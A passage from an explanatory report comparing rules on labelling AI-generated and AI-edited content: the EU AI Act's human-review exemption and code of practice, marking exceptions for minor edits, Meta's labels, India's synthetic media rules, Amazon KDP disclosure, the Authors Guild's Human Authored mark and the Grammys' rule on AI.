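The Act accepts either human review or editorial control. The European Commission describes human review as one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examining the substance of a text, as in academic peer review. The review must at least include fact-checking. Editorial control means that a responsible editor, such as an editor-in-chief, actually uses their authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, including whether its facts are right and its sources trustworthy.

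The EU AI Act's exception for human-reviewed text does not require any change to the wording, and rewording alone does not meet it. Someone who rewrites every sentence for style but checks nothing has not reviewed the text. That person could try to argue that the text is now human work and outside the rule for AI text altogether, but the Act sets no threshold for how much rewriting that takes.

Several things that might look like review do not count:

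- checking only spelling or grammar
- having an editorial policy, without applying it to the text
- leaving the review to an automated system
- approving the text without engaging with what it says

A grammar check does not count as human review under the EU rule, because a false statement can be grammatical. In one of the Commission's examples, a second AI system reviews and edits AI-generated articles, and a human editor then checks their grammar. The articles must still be labelled despite all this editing, because nobody has checked whether they are true. A website must also label AI articles on EU policy that it posts without deliberate review, and the seller of a self-published AI book on climate change must label it if no competent person has reviewed it.

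The book example leaves open whether authors can review their own AI-generated text. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs knowledge and judgement but does not have to be a second person, so a climate scientist who generated such a book and checked it carefully could probably qualify, and could also hold editorial responsibility. An author who knew nothing about the climate probably would not qualify as a reviewer, however long they spent checking.

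The European Commission accepts as adequately reviewed a newspaper article under the control of its editor-in-chief, a research centre's blog after internal peer review, and a listed company's sustainability report after review by, for example, compliance staff. It also accepts an AI-generated public safety warning that an official approved before it went out. This last example is a little surprising because the Commission mentions only approval, which is not supposed to be enough on its own. But the time a proper review takes must depend on the text, and an official who knows which river is rising can check a two-sentence flood warning in under a minute.

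The guidelines are less strict with the press. Media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures, which the definitions of review and control do not affect. This is hard to reconcile with the ban on cursory approval if a newspaper's normal procedure is a quick read by the duty editor. A quick read may be reasonable when a reporter has made the calls and checked the names. If a model wrote the draft, there may be no reporter who did that, so following the same procedure would involve much less checking than before.

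The second condition, editorial responsibility, means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. An individual, an editorial board or a company can hold it. Readers must be able to find out easily who holds it and how to contact them, but this information can be in the website's terms and conditions. The Commission wants the term read in line with EU media law, but the European Media Freedom Act defines editorial responsibility as effective control over what a service publishes, whether or not national law makes anyone liable for it. At a newspaper, the same company will normally meet both definitions. A loose group of volunteers running a news site might control what it publishes without having decided who is legally responsible, and they should probably settle that before relying on the exemption.

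### AI changes after approval

The European Commission says that a "substantive AI intervention" after sign-off ends the exemption for reviewed text. Suppose an editor approves an 800-word article, and AI software then cuts it to 150 words for a phone app and drops the word "alleged" from a sentence about a mayor. The short version needs another review or a label, though the long version is still exempt.

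The Commission's wording is slightly inconsistent. It says that a publisher must treat a text as AI-generated or manipulated if AI is used to "modify, supplement, or reformulate" it after sign-off. Read literally, that includes correcting a comma, but the next sentence adds the word "substantive". Stephenson Harwood reads the two sentences together as covering only material changes. This is surely right, because a change that would not need a person's attention before approval should not need it afterwards.

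Translation is a more common case. The Commission accepts an AI-supported translation of a human-written article without a label if a person has reviewed the translation itself. A publisher that uses software to translate a story into five languages would therefore need to have a person review each translation, or label it. Publishers also pass text to agencies and distributors that may run it through their own tools, and Stephenson Harwood advises publishers to check that their contracts give the labelling duty to whoever decides to do so.

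### The code of practice and its two abandoned categories

Alongside the guidelines, the EU has a voluntary code of practice with practical steps for complying. Six independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office led the drafting. In December 2025 they proposed that all signatories sort content into two categories and show the category in the label.

In *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues defined "fully AI-generated" content as content that an AI system generates autonomously "without human authored authentic content". "AI-assisted" content had "mixed human and AI involvement". Text counted as AI-assisted if the AI system "substantially impacts the content", for instance by rewriting or summarising what a person wrote.

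Read literally, these definitions would have let a person move an AI-written article out of the first category, and so change its label, by adding one sentence of their own. The second category was so wide that a machine's rewrite of a whole article would have had the same label as "seemingly small" alterations with a large effect on meaning, such as removing background noise so that an interviewee seems to be somewhere else. The draft also described the review exemption as a way to avoid disclosing "AI-assisted" text, but the exemption in the Act can also cover text that a machine wrote from start to finish.

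The second draft followed on 5 March 2026, after feedback from hundreds of participants. The European Commission announced in *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) that the two categories were "completely removed", and presented this as part of a general simplification that would give signatories more flexibility and less compliance work. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that they had made anything beyond the Act's obligations voluntary. They did not name the categories as an example, but the categories fit that description because Article 50(4) imposes the same duty on "generated" and "manipulated" text and does not oblige a publisher to tell them apart.

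Lawyers for businesses welcomed the change. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law-firm briefing, said the two categories would have been a "significant ongoing classification burden". AI Central was more critical, and suggested that the Commission had tried and failed to define the most important boundary in the scheme, then deleted the attempt. A journalist who asks a model to restructure a paragraph and an agency that has one write an entire press release are both using generative AI, and publishers now had to decide without criteria which of these uses needed a label.

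That complaint was fair in March, but it applies much less to text since the July guidelines. Under them, a publisher who has properly reviewed an article and takes responsibility for it does not need to know how much of it AI wrote. The question is still open for unreviewed text that AI has changed only slightly.

The European Commission's final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, partly restores the distinction between fully AI-generated and AI-modified material. It includes an optional EU icon in three variants, one for fully AI-generated material, one for material that AI has modified, and one that shows only the letters "AI". In user tests, people noticed and understood the icons better when they carried a word such as "modified". To use these clearer labels, a publisher has to decide which category the material belongs to, which is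 much the same choice that the drafters had dropped as too burdensome. A publisher who doesn't want to make that choice can use the plain icon.

### What a publisher has to record

By March, the drafters had also dropped two record-keeping requirements for reviewed text that they had proposed in December. Publishers would have had to keep the date of each review and approval, and a reference to the approved version, such as a file name or web address.

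Under the final code, a publisher without established editorial procedures needs a policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility and summarizes the measures and staff used for review. The publisher must also make contact details public if they aren't already. It does not have to document the review of any individual text, though it may note what the review involved or what the AI did. Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that media companies already subject to editorial standards can apply their existing procedures instead.

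Even a general overview can show how little time an editor has for each article. If a website publishes 60 AI-written articles a day and employs one editor for eight hours, that editor has at most eight minutes per article. An authority could reasonably ask how anyone checks the facts of a news story in that time.

Still, dropping the two records was probably a mistake. Keeping them would have taken very little work, since most publishing software already stores the date and version of a text. An authority could have compared the approved version with the published one to see whether anything had changed after sign-off, and without that comparison the rule on later AI changes is very hard to enforce. The records could not have shown that a review was careful, because anyone can approve a text without reading it.

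National regulators may expect more than the code requires. In Luxembourg, a bill would put the media regulator, ALIA, in charge of these duties. ALIA says the exemption may apply where an identifiable person proofreads and validates the text, where people can amend or reject what the AI proposes, and where there is "traceability of these interventions". Interventions are difficult to trace without a record, so a publisher in Luxembourg who kept only what the code asks for could find that ALIA expected something closer to the December draft.

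The Commission found the code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while everyone else has to show that their own methods are good enough. But the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that signing is not a safe harbour, since national authorities can still investigate what a signatory does. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, also expects much to depend on how those authorities assess compliance.

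The European Commission (2026) lists 192 signatories of the section on labelling. They include the Lithuanian news sites 15min, Delfi and Lrytas and several Greek ones, but most are not news publishers. Newspapers have less reason to sign than other companies because the guidelines already let them rely on their own procedures.

### What readers are not told

The best argument for the exemption is accountability. A label tells readers that a machine produced the text, but it doesn't help them if the text is wrong. A named publisher with legal responsibility gives them someone to complain to and perhaps sue. The exemption also gives publishers a reason to check their articles, while a small website that cannot afford to review its AI-written council reports can still publish them with a label.

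Detailed records could also threaten press freedom. If newsrooms had to record in detail how they used AI in each story and what the editor changed, authorities could ask to see those records, which might reveal unpublished material or even a source. The final code says that its review requirements must not affect editorial independence or the protection of sources. These concerns are a good reason not to require detailed logs, but recording a date and a file name would hardly have put a source at risk.

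Another worry is that people ignore labels they see everywhere. In June 2026 the European Broadcasting Union and several groups representing private broadcasters wrote to the Commission about its draft guidelines. One of the union's lawyers said in EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026), "If warning messages become ubiquitous, people will stop noticing them." The letter was about deepfakes, but the point applies at least as well to text. If most newsrooms drafted with AI and labelled every such article, readers would learn little from the labels. But the broadcasters would have to do the labelling themselves, which gives them a reason to object, and their press release offered no evidence that readers behave this way.

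However, the exemption may leave readers of a reviewed article unaware that AI wrote it. eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* quotes a statement on the code's launch, which said that Europeans "have a right to know whether what they see, hear or read" comes from AI. That right does not appear to depend on whether an editor has checked the facts.

The final code's explanation of the label makes the exemption harder to defend. According to the recitals, the label is meant to tell people that a text is artificial in origin, not whether they can trust it. Review can make an AI-written article more trustworthy, but it can't change where the article came from, so a label meant to disclose origin should appear on reviewed articles too. The exemption makes sense if the label is meant to warn readers about unchecked text, but an icon reading "AI generated" doesn't make clear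 that nobody checked the article. The European Commission gives both purposes in its guidelines, which mention reducing misinformation and deception as well as helping people make informed decisions. The exemption is consistent with reducing misinformation, but it leaves readers less informed about where a text came from.

Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from a missing label about how an article was produced. The article may be human work, an AI draft that an expert spent two hours checking, an AI draft that an editor skimmed in two minutes, or an unreviewed AI text whose publisher is breaking the law. The published contact details show who is responsible, but not what that person checked. Article 50(2) separately requires AI providers to put machine-readable marks in their output, even if a person later reviews it, but few readers will look for such a mark in a news story.

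Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the national authority. The most likely reason for suspicion is an obvious error, such as a quotation from someone who does not exist, but even that is weak evidence because careful reviewers also miss errors. The authority would have to ask the publisher whether anyone reviewed the article, and the code does not require the publisher to keep a record of the review.

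Publishers could solve most of this by adding a line under the article saying that AI drafted it and naming the editor who checked it. Readers would then know where the text came from and who is responsible for it. The Act allows such a line but doesn't require it, so a publisher who thinks it would put readers off can lawfully leave it out.

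## Rules that excuse minor AI edits to human material

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output, such as watermarks or metadata (information stored in the file alongside the content). It has two exceptions for small changes, so whether a provider has to add the mark depends on what the system did to the user's material. Without these exceptions, the rules would cover a large share of all published photographs, including a wedding portrait that is human work apart from the use of AI software to remove red-eye.

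The exceptions matter a lot because the mark need not show how much AI changed a file. Providers must let people detect that AI generated or manipulated a file, but the European Commission does not require them to record the file's editing history. A photograph to which AI added one dog can therefore carry the same mark as a picture generated entirely by AI.

### Standard editing and substantial alteration

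In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission defines standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating new content. Small improvements to grammar, readability, quality and format qualify. An edit does not qualify if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". The other exception covers a system that does not substantially alter the user's input or its semantics (what it conveys). Whether an alteration is substantial depends on the format, the type of media and any effect on meaning, style or intent. Because the two tests are so similar, the Commission gives a single list of examples for both.

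| Material | No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Correcting grammar and spelling, minor polishing, translation | Summaries, rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Photographs | Removing red-eye or dust spots, minor cropping, blurring faces, colouring a black-and-white picture | Inserting, removing or replacing people or objects in a way that changes the meaning |
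| Faces and bodies | Minor cosmetic corrections | Replacing a face, substantially modifying it, changing body shape or skin colour |
| Sound and video | Noise reduction, compression, transcription | Realistic speech in a particular person's voice, realistic video of events that never happened |

In this table, whether an edit needs a mark depends very little on how much it changes. A translation replaces every word and colouring an old photograph changes nearly every pixel, but neither needs a mark. A summary does need one, even if it consists entirely of the author's own sentences, because leaving out the rest can change what the text conveys.

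Exempting all AI translations is lenient, since a mistranslation can reverse the meaning of a sentence. But the exemption applies only to the hidden mark. A newspaper must still follow the separate rule on reviewing or labelling the text it publishes.

The European Commission's exemption for colouring is harder to explain. The software has to invent colours that the film never recorded, and in a portrait it must choose a skin tone, although changing a person's skin colour is on the list of edits that need a mark. The Commission also exempts "pixel filling", in which software extends the edges of a picture to fit a different shape of screen. Both edits add something new, so they don't fit the definition of standard editing very well. They fit better under the other exception, as additions that usually leave the meaning unchanged. But the invented colour of a uniform could be the most important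 thing in the picture for a historian who wants to know which army a soldier belonged to.

Style causes a similar problem for text. A user might ask a chatbot to make a stiff letter friendlier without changing its meaning. Under the definition, a material change of style goes beyond standard editing. But in the list of examples, the rewriting that needs a mark changes "style, structure and meaning", which suggests that a change of tone alone might not need one.

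Many programs can make both kinds of edit. The European Commission applies the exception to each output separately, so a photo-editing program must mark a picture if it inserts a dog but not if it only straightens the horizon. This works well when the type of edit determines whether the exception applies, but badly when that depends on what the picture is for, because the software usually has no information about its purpose.

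### When an altered photograph becomes a deepfake

Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake has a separate duty to disclose this in a way that people can see or hear without special tools. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, recording or video that resembles something existing, such as a person, place or event, and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

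The European Commission reads this definition broadly. It takes "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of an invented person can be a deepfake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower cannot. A picture can qualify even if the publisher did not mean to deceive anyone, because the test is how it would appear to the people likely to see it, including children or older people if the publisher can foresee that they will.

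Small edits can fall outside the definition because changing insignificant aspects of an existing picture may have little effect on whether a viewer would be right to trust it. The European Commission gives the examples of removing a passer-by, correcting colour, adjusting lighting and reducing noise, but adds that this depends on the context.

If a carmaker photographs a new model on a city street and uses AI to remove a passerby, the advertisement needs no label, because the passerby's presence would not matter to people choosing a car. The European Commission would even accept a fully AI-generated street behind the car, as long as the advertisement did not mislead people about the car.

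A newspaper then uses a photograph of the same street, with the same man removed, to illustrate a story about shops losing their customers, so the empty pavement now serves as evidence for the story. The European Commission warns that substantial AI editing of background details in journalistic images, beyond standard editorial practice, may affect how people judge their authenticity. If the story were about new traffic lights, the missing man would matter less, and the newspaper could argue that removing one person was not "substantial". That argument would be risky, because people look at news photographs partly to learn who and what was there.

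Advertisers can't rely on the passer-by example in every case either. A hotel that had AI remove 200 sunbathers from a photograph of its beach would be editing only the background, but a quiet beach is part of what it is selling. The European Commission treats AI images that make a product look better than it is as deepfakes, and the same reasoning should apply to the beach. Film-makers have more freedom because audiences don't expect the prairie behind the actors to be real, though they do expect real scenery in a documentary.

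Under Article 50(2), the company that supplies a photo editor has to mark the removal of a person only if this changes the meaning of the picture. The publisher knows whether the picture is for a car advertisement or a news story, but the supplier does not, because it receives the same picture and instruction in both cases. The cautious solution is to mark every removal. This does little harm while the mark stays hidden in the file, but a platform may turn it into a visible label.

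### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began labelling images, video and audio "Made with AI" in May 2024, before the EU's rules applied. It added the label when users declared that they had used AI, or when it found industry-standard signals of AI use in the file. Some photo-editing programs wrote such a signal whenever a photographer used a generative tool, however small the edit.

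Within weeks, photographers complained that Meta had labelled their real photographs. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found the label on an old picture of a basketball game and suspected that a cropping tool had caused it. Removing a speck of dust with Photoshop's generative tool could trigger the label, but removing it with an older retouching tool did not, even though the finished pictures might look identical.

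Meta's "Made with AI" label suggested that AI had produced the whole picture, and Meta applied it based on the tool the photographer had used, regardless of how much the tool had changed the picture. In July 2024 Meta admitted that the label had not always matched people's expectations and changed the wording to "AI info", which people could click for an explanation. The new wording corrected the exaggeration, but Meta still applied the label based on the tool used.

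In September 2024 Meta also changed where the label appears. Content that AI generated keeps a visible "AI info" label, but for content that AI only edited, the information is now in the post's menu, where few people will look for it. This helps a photographer who used AI to remove a speck of dust. It would also hide the label on a picture of a political rally to which AI had added a thousand people, unless Meta noticed the picture and applied the more prominent label it reserves for content with a high risk of deceiving the public on important matters.

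Part of the difficulty is that people disagree on what counts as an altered photograph. Tech Policy Press suggests that most people would not call a cropped or colour-corrected picture altered, and that people would probably also largely agree about adding or removing things. It expects them to be divided about touched-up faces. The ordinary idea of an authentic photograph is also changing because phone cameras now have AI editing built in.

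YouTube asks creators to judge the effect of their own edits. Creators know why they made an edit, which a company can't tell from metadata. YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* exempts minor edits that are mainly aesthetic and could not mislead viewers "about what actually happened". Removing a speck of dust clearly qualifies. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* words the rule differently, requiring disclosure when AI is used to "meaningfully alter or generate photorealistic content", and gives altering footage of a real event or place as an example. A creator who removes a passer-by from a travel video has altered footage of a real place, so whether they must disclose the edit depends on how "meaningfully" is interpreted.

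### India's exception for "routine or good-faith" edits

India legally requires platforms to label realistic synthetic media. Its rules took effect on 20 February 2026, and in August a minister described them to parliament as part of the country's response to deepfakes (IANS, *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown*, 2026). They cover "synthetically generated information". According to the legal news service SCC Online (2026), this means audio or visual material that someone has artificially or algorithmically created or altered using a computer, so that it appears real and depicts a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to find "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event".

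Large social media platforms must ask users whether a post fits this description, check the answer by technical means and label the post prominently if it does. They must also try to block some material, including false depictions of people or events that are likely to deceive. Misjudging whether an edit is minor can therefore have more serious consequences than in the EU, where the publisher of a deepfake mainly has to label it.

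Read literally, the definition covers almost any digitally altered photograph of a person, because it does not mention AI and a photograph of a real person looks like a real person. A legal expert quoted in *The fine print of perfection* (Bose, 2026) called the definition "intentionally broad". But it is in some ways narrower than the EU's definition of a deepfake, which also includes objects and places. The carmaker's picture would probably fall outside the Indian rules once the passer-by was removed, since it would show neither a person nor an event, and the hotel's empty beach might too.

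Whether a minor AI edit to a photograph of a person is excused depends almost entirely on three exclusions. The most important covers "routine or good-faith editing", including colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression, that does not "materially alter, distort, or misrepresent the substance, context, or meaning". Another covers the routine or good-faith preparation of documents, teaching materials and research, unless it produces a false document. The third covers improvements to such things as accessibility, clarity or translation. It has no good-faith wording, but it applies only if the user leaves every material part of the recording unchanged.

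India's IT ministry (MeitY) lists cropping, brightness correction, subtitles and the blurring of faces or number plates as examples of edits that do not make content synthetic in *IT Act & Rules*, its answers to common questions about the rules. These examples resemble the European Commission's and, like the Commission's guidelines, are not binding.

The October 2025 draft was much wider. It covered text, had no exclusion for routine edits, and required a label that took up at least 10 percent of the content. WITNESS (2025), a human rights group that works with video, warned that AI-assisted editing, captioning and translation could all need this label, and that the burden would fall hardest on people outside the mainstream media. A local reporter who used AI to subtitle an interview might have had to cover a tenth of the picture with a label. The ministry dropped the fixed size, added the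 exclusions and took pure text out of the definition. An AI-written article therefore needs no label under these rules, even if no person has reviewed it. SFLC.in, a digital rights group, welcomed the exemptions for good-faith use and for text in its *SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules*.

### What good faith adds

An edit has to be routine *or* in good faith, so an unusual edit can qualify if the person making it is honest. Suppose a family has AI remove a stranger from the background of a wedding photograph. Some people would not call this routine, because it goes further than correcting the colours. But the family does not mean to mislead anyone, and the picture still shows the same wedding, so the exclusion should apply.

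Good faith alone doesn't excuse an edit. A campaigner who sincerely remembers a full hall might use AI to fill the empty seats in a photograph of a rally, but the picture would still materially misrepresent the event. A routine technique doesn't excuse a dishonest edit either. Cropping is routine, but cropping a photograph so that a man defending himself looks like an attacker distorts the context.

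In each of these cases, whether an edit is excused depends on how it affects meaning. Motive matters only for extending the exclusion to honest but unusual edits, and the EU's deepfake rule does not consider it. A platform would struggle to apply a test of motive, because it can look for metadata or traces of AI in a file but cannot detect why someone made an edit.

Critics have focused on the parts of the test that platforms cannot avoid. Nishith Desai Associates (2026), a law firm that commented on the draft, notes that platforms will have to decide for themselves whether a picture is indistinguishable from reality and whether a change is "material" or merely technical. Nanda (2026), in *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*, objects that realism is not the same as deception, since a realistic picture may be art or satire. An Indian law professor makes a related complaint in The Week's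 *From draft to notification* (2026), that the duty to label depends on how viewers are likely to perceive something rather than on harm or intent to deceive.

It is hard to write a rule about misleading pictures that doesn't depend partly on what people would take them to show. A test of intention would excuse the campaigner with the full hall. The more serious problem is that India leaves the decision to platforms, which know much less about a picture than the person who edited it. A platform that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic material through can lose its safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for what its users post. It doesn't run that risk by wrongly labelling a retouched photograph, so a cautious platform will label too much. Nishith Desai Associates and The Week both expect people to stop noticing the labels if that happens.

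Detection tools are likely to add to the errors. WITNESS's *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) reports that current tools give inconsistent results across file types and contexts, and objects that the rules give users no way to challenge a wrong decision. The metadata the rules require will not help much either, because it identifies the platform whose tools someone used but not what AI did to the picture. A reporter who used AI to subtitle an interview could not use the metadata to prove that the footage was untouched.

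Meta's 2024 solution would not meet these requirements. Once an edited picture counts as synthetic, its label has to be prominent, so a platform can't put the label in a menu to satisfy photographers. The platform has to decide whether the edit was material, a decision Meta avoided by treating all AI edits alike.

### The same wrinkles in four pictures

Under both the EU and Indian rules, an edit's effect on what a picture conveys matters more than the edit itself, so the same retouching can be minor in one setting and substantial in another. Face retouching is a common example. Law.asia mentions Facetune, a retouching app marketed to influencers, and warns that the Indian rules could affect "countless creators". The European Commission says cosmetic adjustments may be too minor to create a deepfake, but it wants a machine-readable mark for "substantial facial modification" and does not say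 how much smoothing is substantial.

If a woman posts a picture for her friends after AI has removed the wrinkles around her eyes, the EU Act does not require her to label it, because the Act does not apply to personal, non-professional use. An Indian platform must still ask her whether the picture is synthetic, and she can reasonably answer no. If the picture appears on her employer's website, the use is professional, but the edit is still cosmetic because hardly anyone relies on a staff portrait to show wrinkles accurately.

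If an advertisement for eye cream uses AI to remove a woman's wrinkles, her smooth skin is a claim about the product. The picture would probably be a deepfake in the EU and would need a label in India, where a platform might even have to block it as deceptive. If a newspaper prints a similarly smoothed portrait of a politician whose health has become an election issue, voters may think she has recovered, even if the picture editor only wanted her to look her best.

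## Amazon, the Authors Guild and the music industry

Amazon's rule for Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), its self-publishing service, depends on whether a person or a machine originally created the text. The rule applies the same way however much a person then edits the text, and however the edits change its meaning.

### Amazon's rule about origin

Amazon's *Content Guidelines* define AI-generated content as "text, images, or translations created by an AI-based ...", "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". Authors must disclose this content, including AI-generated cover images, whenever they publish a new book or republish an edited one. If authors created the content themselves and used AI to "edit, refine, error-check, or otherwise improve" it, Amazon calls it AI-assisted and does not require disclosure. Authors also don't have to disclose using a chatbot only for ideas.

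The wording of Amazon's AI rules dates from September 2023. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compares the live page with 94 archived copies and finds the AI section unchanged. This contradicts IndieAuthor Weekly, which wrote in November 2026 that Amazon had tightened its AI rules during the year. Entangled Text sells AI writing software, so it has an interest in the subject, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

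Authors make the disclosure to Amazon, which does not pass it on to readers. The Independent's *Amazon to require some authors to disclose the use of AI material* reported in 2023 that the company would not publicly identify AI books, though a spokesperson said this might change. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, had asked for labels on book listings, and wrote in *Amazon's New Disclosure Policy for AI-Generated Book Content* that Amazon had not yet agreed. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,419 self-published novels and other works of genre fiction sold on Amazon since 2023. None told readers whether it contained AI text. A detector flagged more than a quarter of the text as AI-generated in 20 percent of the books, and a smaller share in another 17.1 percent.

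Those figures do not show how many authors broke Amazon's rule. Some may have told Amazon privately about their AI use. The researchers also counted every passage that the detector did not label as human-written, which could include an author's own prose that AI had polished.

Readers have to guess whether an unlabeled book is AI-generated. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) studied 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found suspicions of AI authorship in 4.4 percent of them. Some reviewers had specific evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow writing, which they could also apply to a human author's book.

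Amazon does not explain why it disregards later editing, but there are good reasons for the rule. Nobody has to measure the editing or decide how much is enough, and authors normally know whether they or a chatbot wrote the first version. If Amazon exempted "substantially edited" books, someone could also generate fifty novels, run them through a program that swaps in synonyms, and claim the exemption for each.

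Amazon puts a thoroughly rewritten AI draft in the same category as an untouched one. A novelist might spend a year reworking an AI draft until hardly a sentence of it survives. American copyright law would probably give the novelist rights in the rewriting, but Amazon requires the same disclosure from the novelist as from someone who uploaded the draft unread. This does little harm while only Amazon sees the disclosure, but the novelist could fairly complain if Amazon labelled both listings "AI-generated".

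A second problem is that an author can avoid the rule more easily by writing the first draft than by editing AI output afterwards. Suppose someone writes a clumsy first draft and has AI rewrite every sentence. Most of the published wording is then the AI's, yet the author can argue that AI only refined or improved the text. Amazon could answer that the tool had created "the actual content", but its guidelines don't limit how much improvement counts as assistance.

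The exemption for ideas is also open to argument. A writer who reads an AI-written chapter and then writes a new version from memory has arguably only brainstormed with AI, while one who types over the same chapter line by line has edited AI-generated text, even though the two finished chapters could be equally different from the original. Amazon avoids measuring the editing, but an author still has to decide when a text has become their own creation.

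Under the rule, an author who writes a novel in Spanish and has AI translate it into English must disclose the English edition as AI-generated, even if a bilingual editor corrects every page. The European Commission, by contrast, lets AI providers leave translations unmarked.

Amazon uses software and human reviewers to enforce its guidelines. It may ask for more information about a book before selling it, and authors can appeal a removal. The guidelines set no specific penalty for failing to disclose AI content. In September 2026, a spokesperson told Fortune that Amazon removes books that break its rules "whether AI-generated or not" (Rogelberg, 2026, *'They're likely to get squeezed'*).

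That month Amazon also cut the number of new titles a KDP user could add each week from ten per format to two. The limit took effect on 21 September, Holloway (2026) reports in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*. Amazon's announcement did not mention AI, but Holloway has no doubt that AI-generated titles are the reason. If the aim is to slow a flood of books, a cap makes sense because it works without anyone having to find out who wrote them. But it still allows 104 e-books a year, and it delays human authors who want to republish a long backlist.

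### The Human Authored mark

Amazon asks authors to disclose their use of AI, while the Authors Guild offers a "Human Authored" certification that lets them advertise that they did not use it. The Guild launched the certification in January 2025, and since March 2026 anyone with a book published in the United States has been able to apply. According to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, humans must have written the text, except for a "very small or trifling" amount that AI generated or modified.

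The Guild permits spelling and grammar tools that work on single words, and authors can also use AI to make an index or help think of a title. AI may not rewrite full sentences. The Guild's rule of thumb is that a tool has done too much if it is "adding text or appreciably changing text, rather than merely correcting errors". The kind of change therefore matters at least as much as the amount, even though the definition mentions only the amount. A thousand corrected commas should be fine, but a few paragraphs that AI has reworked for style could disqualify the book.

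The Guild says it follows the US Copyright Office on what counts as de minimis. But one AI-written chapter disqualifies a whole book under the Guild's terms, while the Copyright Office can still register the rest.

The Guild has had more difficulty with AI-generated ideas. At the launch it said that using AI for research or brainstorming did not disqualify a book. It later removed "brainstorming" and "outlining" from the definition because, according to *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms*, people could read those words as allowing detailed outlines that replace human creativity. The Guild now accepts both "only at a very high level", according to its FAQ. Using AI to develop characters and plot "falls outside of the spirit" of the certification, even if no AI text appears in the book. It is unclear whether such a book is ineligible or only discouraged, since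 the definition itself concerns the text.

To use the mark, an author verifies their identity, signs a licence agreement promising that the book meets the definition, and gets a registration number for that title. Every co-author must sign. Registration is free for Guild members and costs others $10 per title. The Guild limits how many new titles one person can register in a year. Anyone can look up a book in its database.

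The Authors Guild does not check the manuscripts, because it knows of no reliable test for AI text. It relies on monitoring and on reports from readers and other authors. If a certified book contains more AI text than the terms allow, the author has breached the licence and infringed the Guild's trademark, and may have defrauded buyers. The Guild says it will send legal demands, ask retailers to remove such books and sue if necessary. It warns that fraudulent users could owe significant damages.

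An honest author could also get into trouble. Suppose a freelance editor uses a chatbot to rewrite hundreds of sentences in a manuscript and doesn't tell the author. If the author then certifies the book, the promise about the text is false, but the author has not committed fraud, which normally requires an intention to deceive.

Critics call this an honour system. The Guild replies that publishing contracts work the same way: authors promise that a book is original, and publishers rely on that promise without checking it. The comparison is fair for legal liability, but a publisher who suspects plagiarism can compare the book with the one it was copied from, and suspected AI text usually has no such original. Rogelberg reports that in March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* over allegations that its author had used AI, which she denied. The Guild could face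 a similar dispute over a certified book and have little evidence beyond the author's word.

Writers' groups in other countries have joined the scheme. The Society of Authors handles books published in the United Kingdom. Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026) reports that the Canadian union opened the scheme to almost 3,000 members in November. The Canadian terms apparently still allow AI for outlining, so the label may mean slightly different things in the two countries. Austrian publishers rejected an "AI-free" sticker as unworkable and chose a model contract that requires disclosure.

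### How the same book fares under both rules

Amazon and the Guild disagree in both directions:

| Book | Amazon | Human Authored |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft that a person has thoroughly rewritten | Author must disclose | Ineligible if more than a trifling amount of AI text survives |
| Person's draft in which AI has rewritten every sentence | Probably no disclosure | Ineligible |
| Person's text with an AI-made index | Author must disclose, on a literal reading | Eligible |

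The second book is the most awkward for readers because its author can truthfully tell Amazon that it is AI-assisted, even though it contains far more AI wording than the Guild allows. The third book's index is trivial, but it is text "created by an AI-based tool", and Amazon makes no exception for small amounts.

### The Grammys and Bandcamp

The Recording Academy, which runs the Grammy Awards, has had a rule on AI since June 2023. Its *69th GRAMMY Awards Rules & Guidelines* (2026), which apply to the awards in February 2027, require the human authorship in a work to be "meaningful and more than de minimis", and define de minimis as "lacking significance or importance; so minor as to merit disregard". The rule does not limit how much AI a recording can contain.

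The human contribution must also be relevant to the award. If a person writes the words and melody and an AI voice sings them, the song can compete for a songwriting award but not for a vocal performance award. If AI writes the song and a person sings it, it can compete for the performance award but not the songwriting award. Whoever is responsible for the AI material cannot win an award for that part.

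A contribution can be more than negligible without being meaningful, a gap much like the one between "not merely trivial" and "substantial" in the old copyright cases. Harvey Mason Jr., the Academy's chief executive, treated the two as the same in 2023. He told the Associated Press that a "more than de minimis amount" of human work "to us means a meaningful way", according to Rolling Stone India. He also ruled out an award for "someone who just prompted AI", MyJoyOnline reports, so if Jason Allen's 624 prompts had produced a song, they would probably not have been enough for a Grammy.

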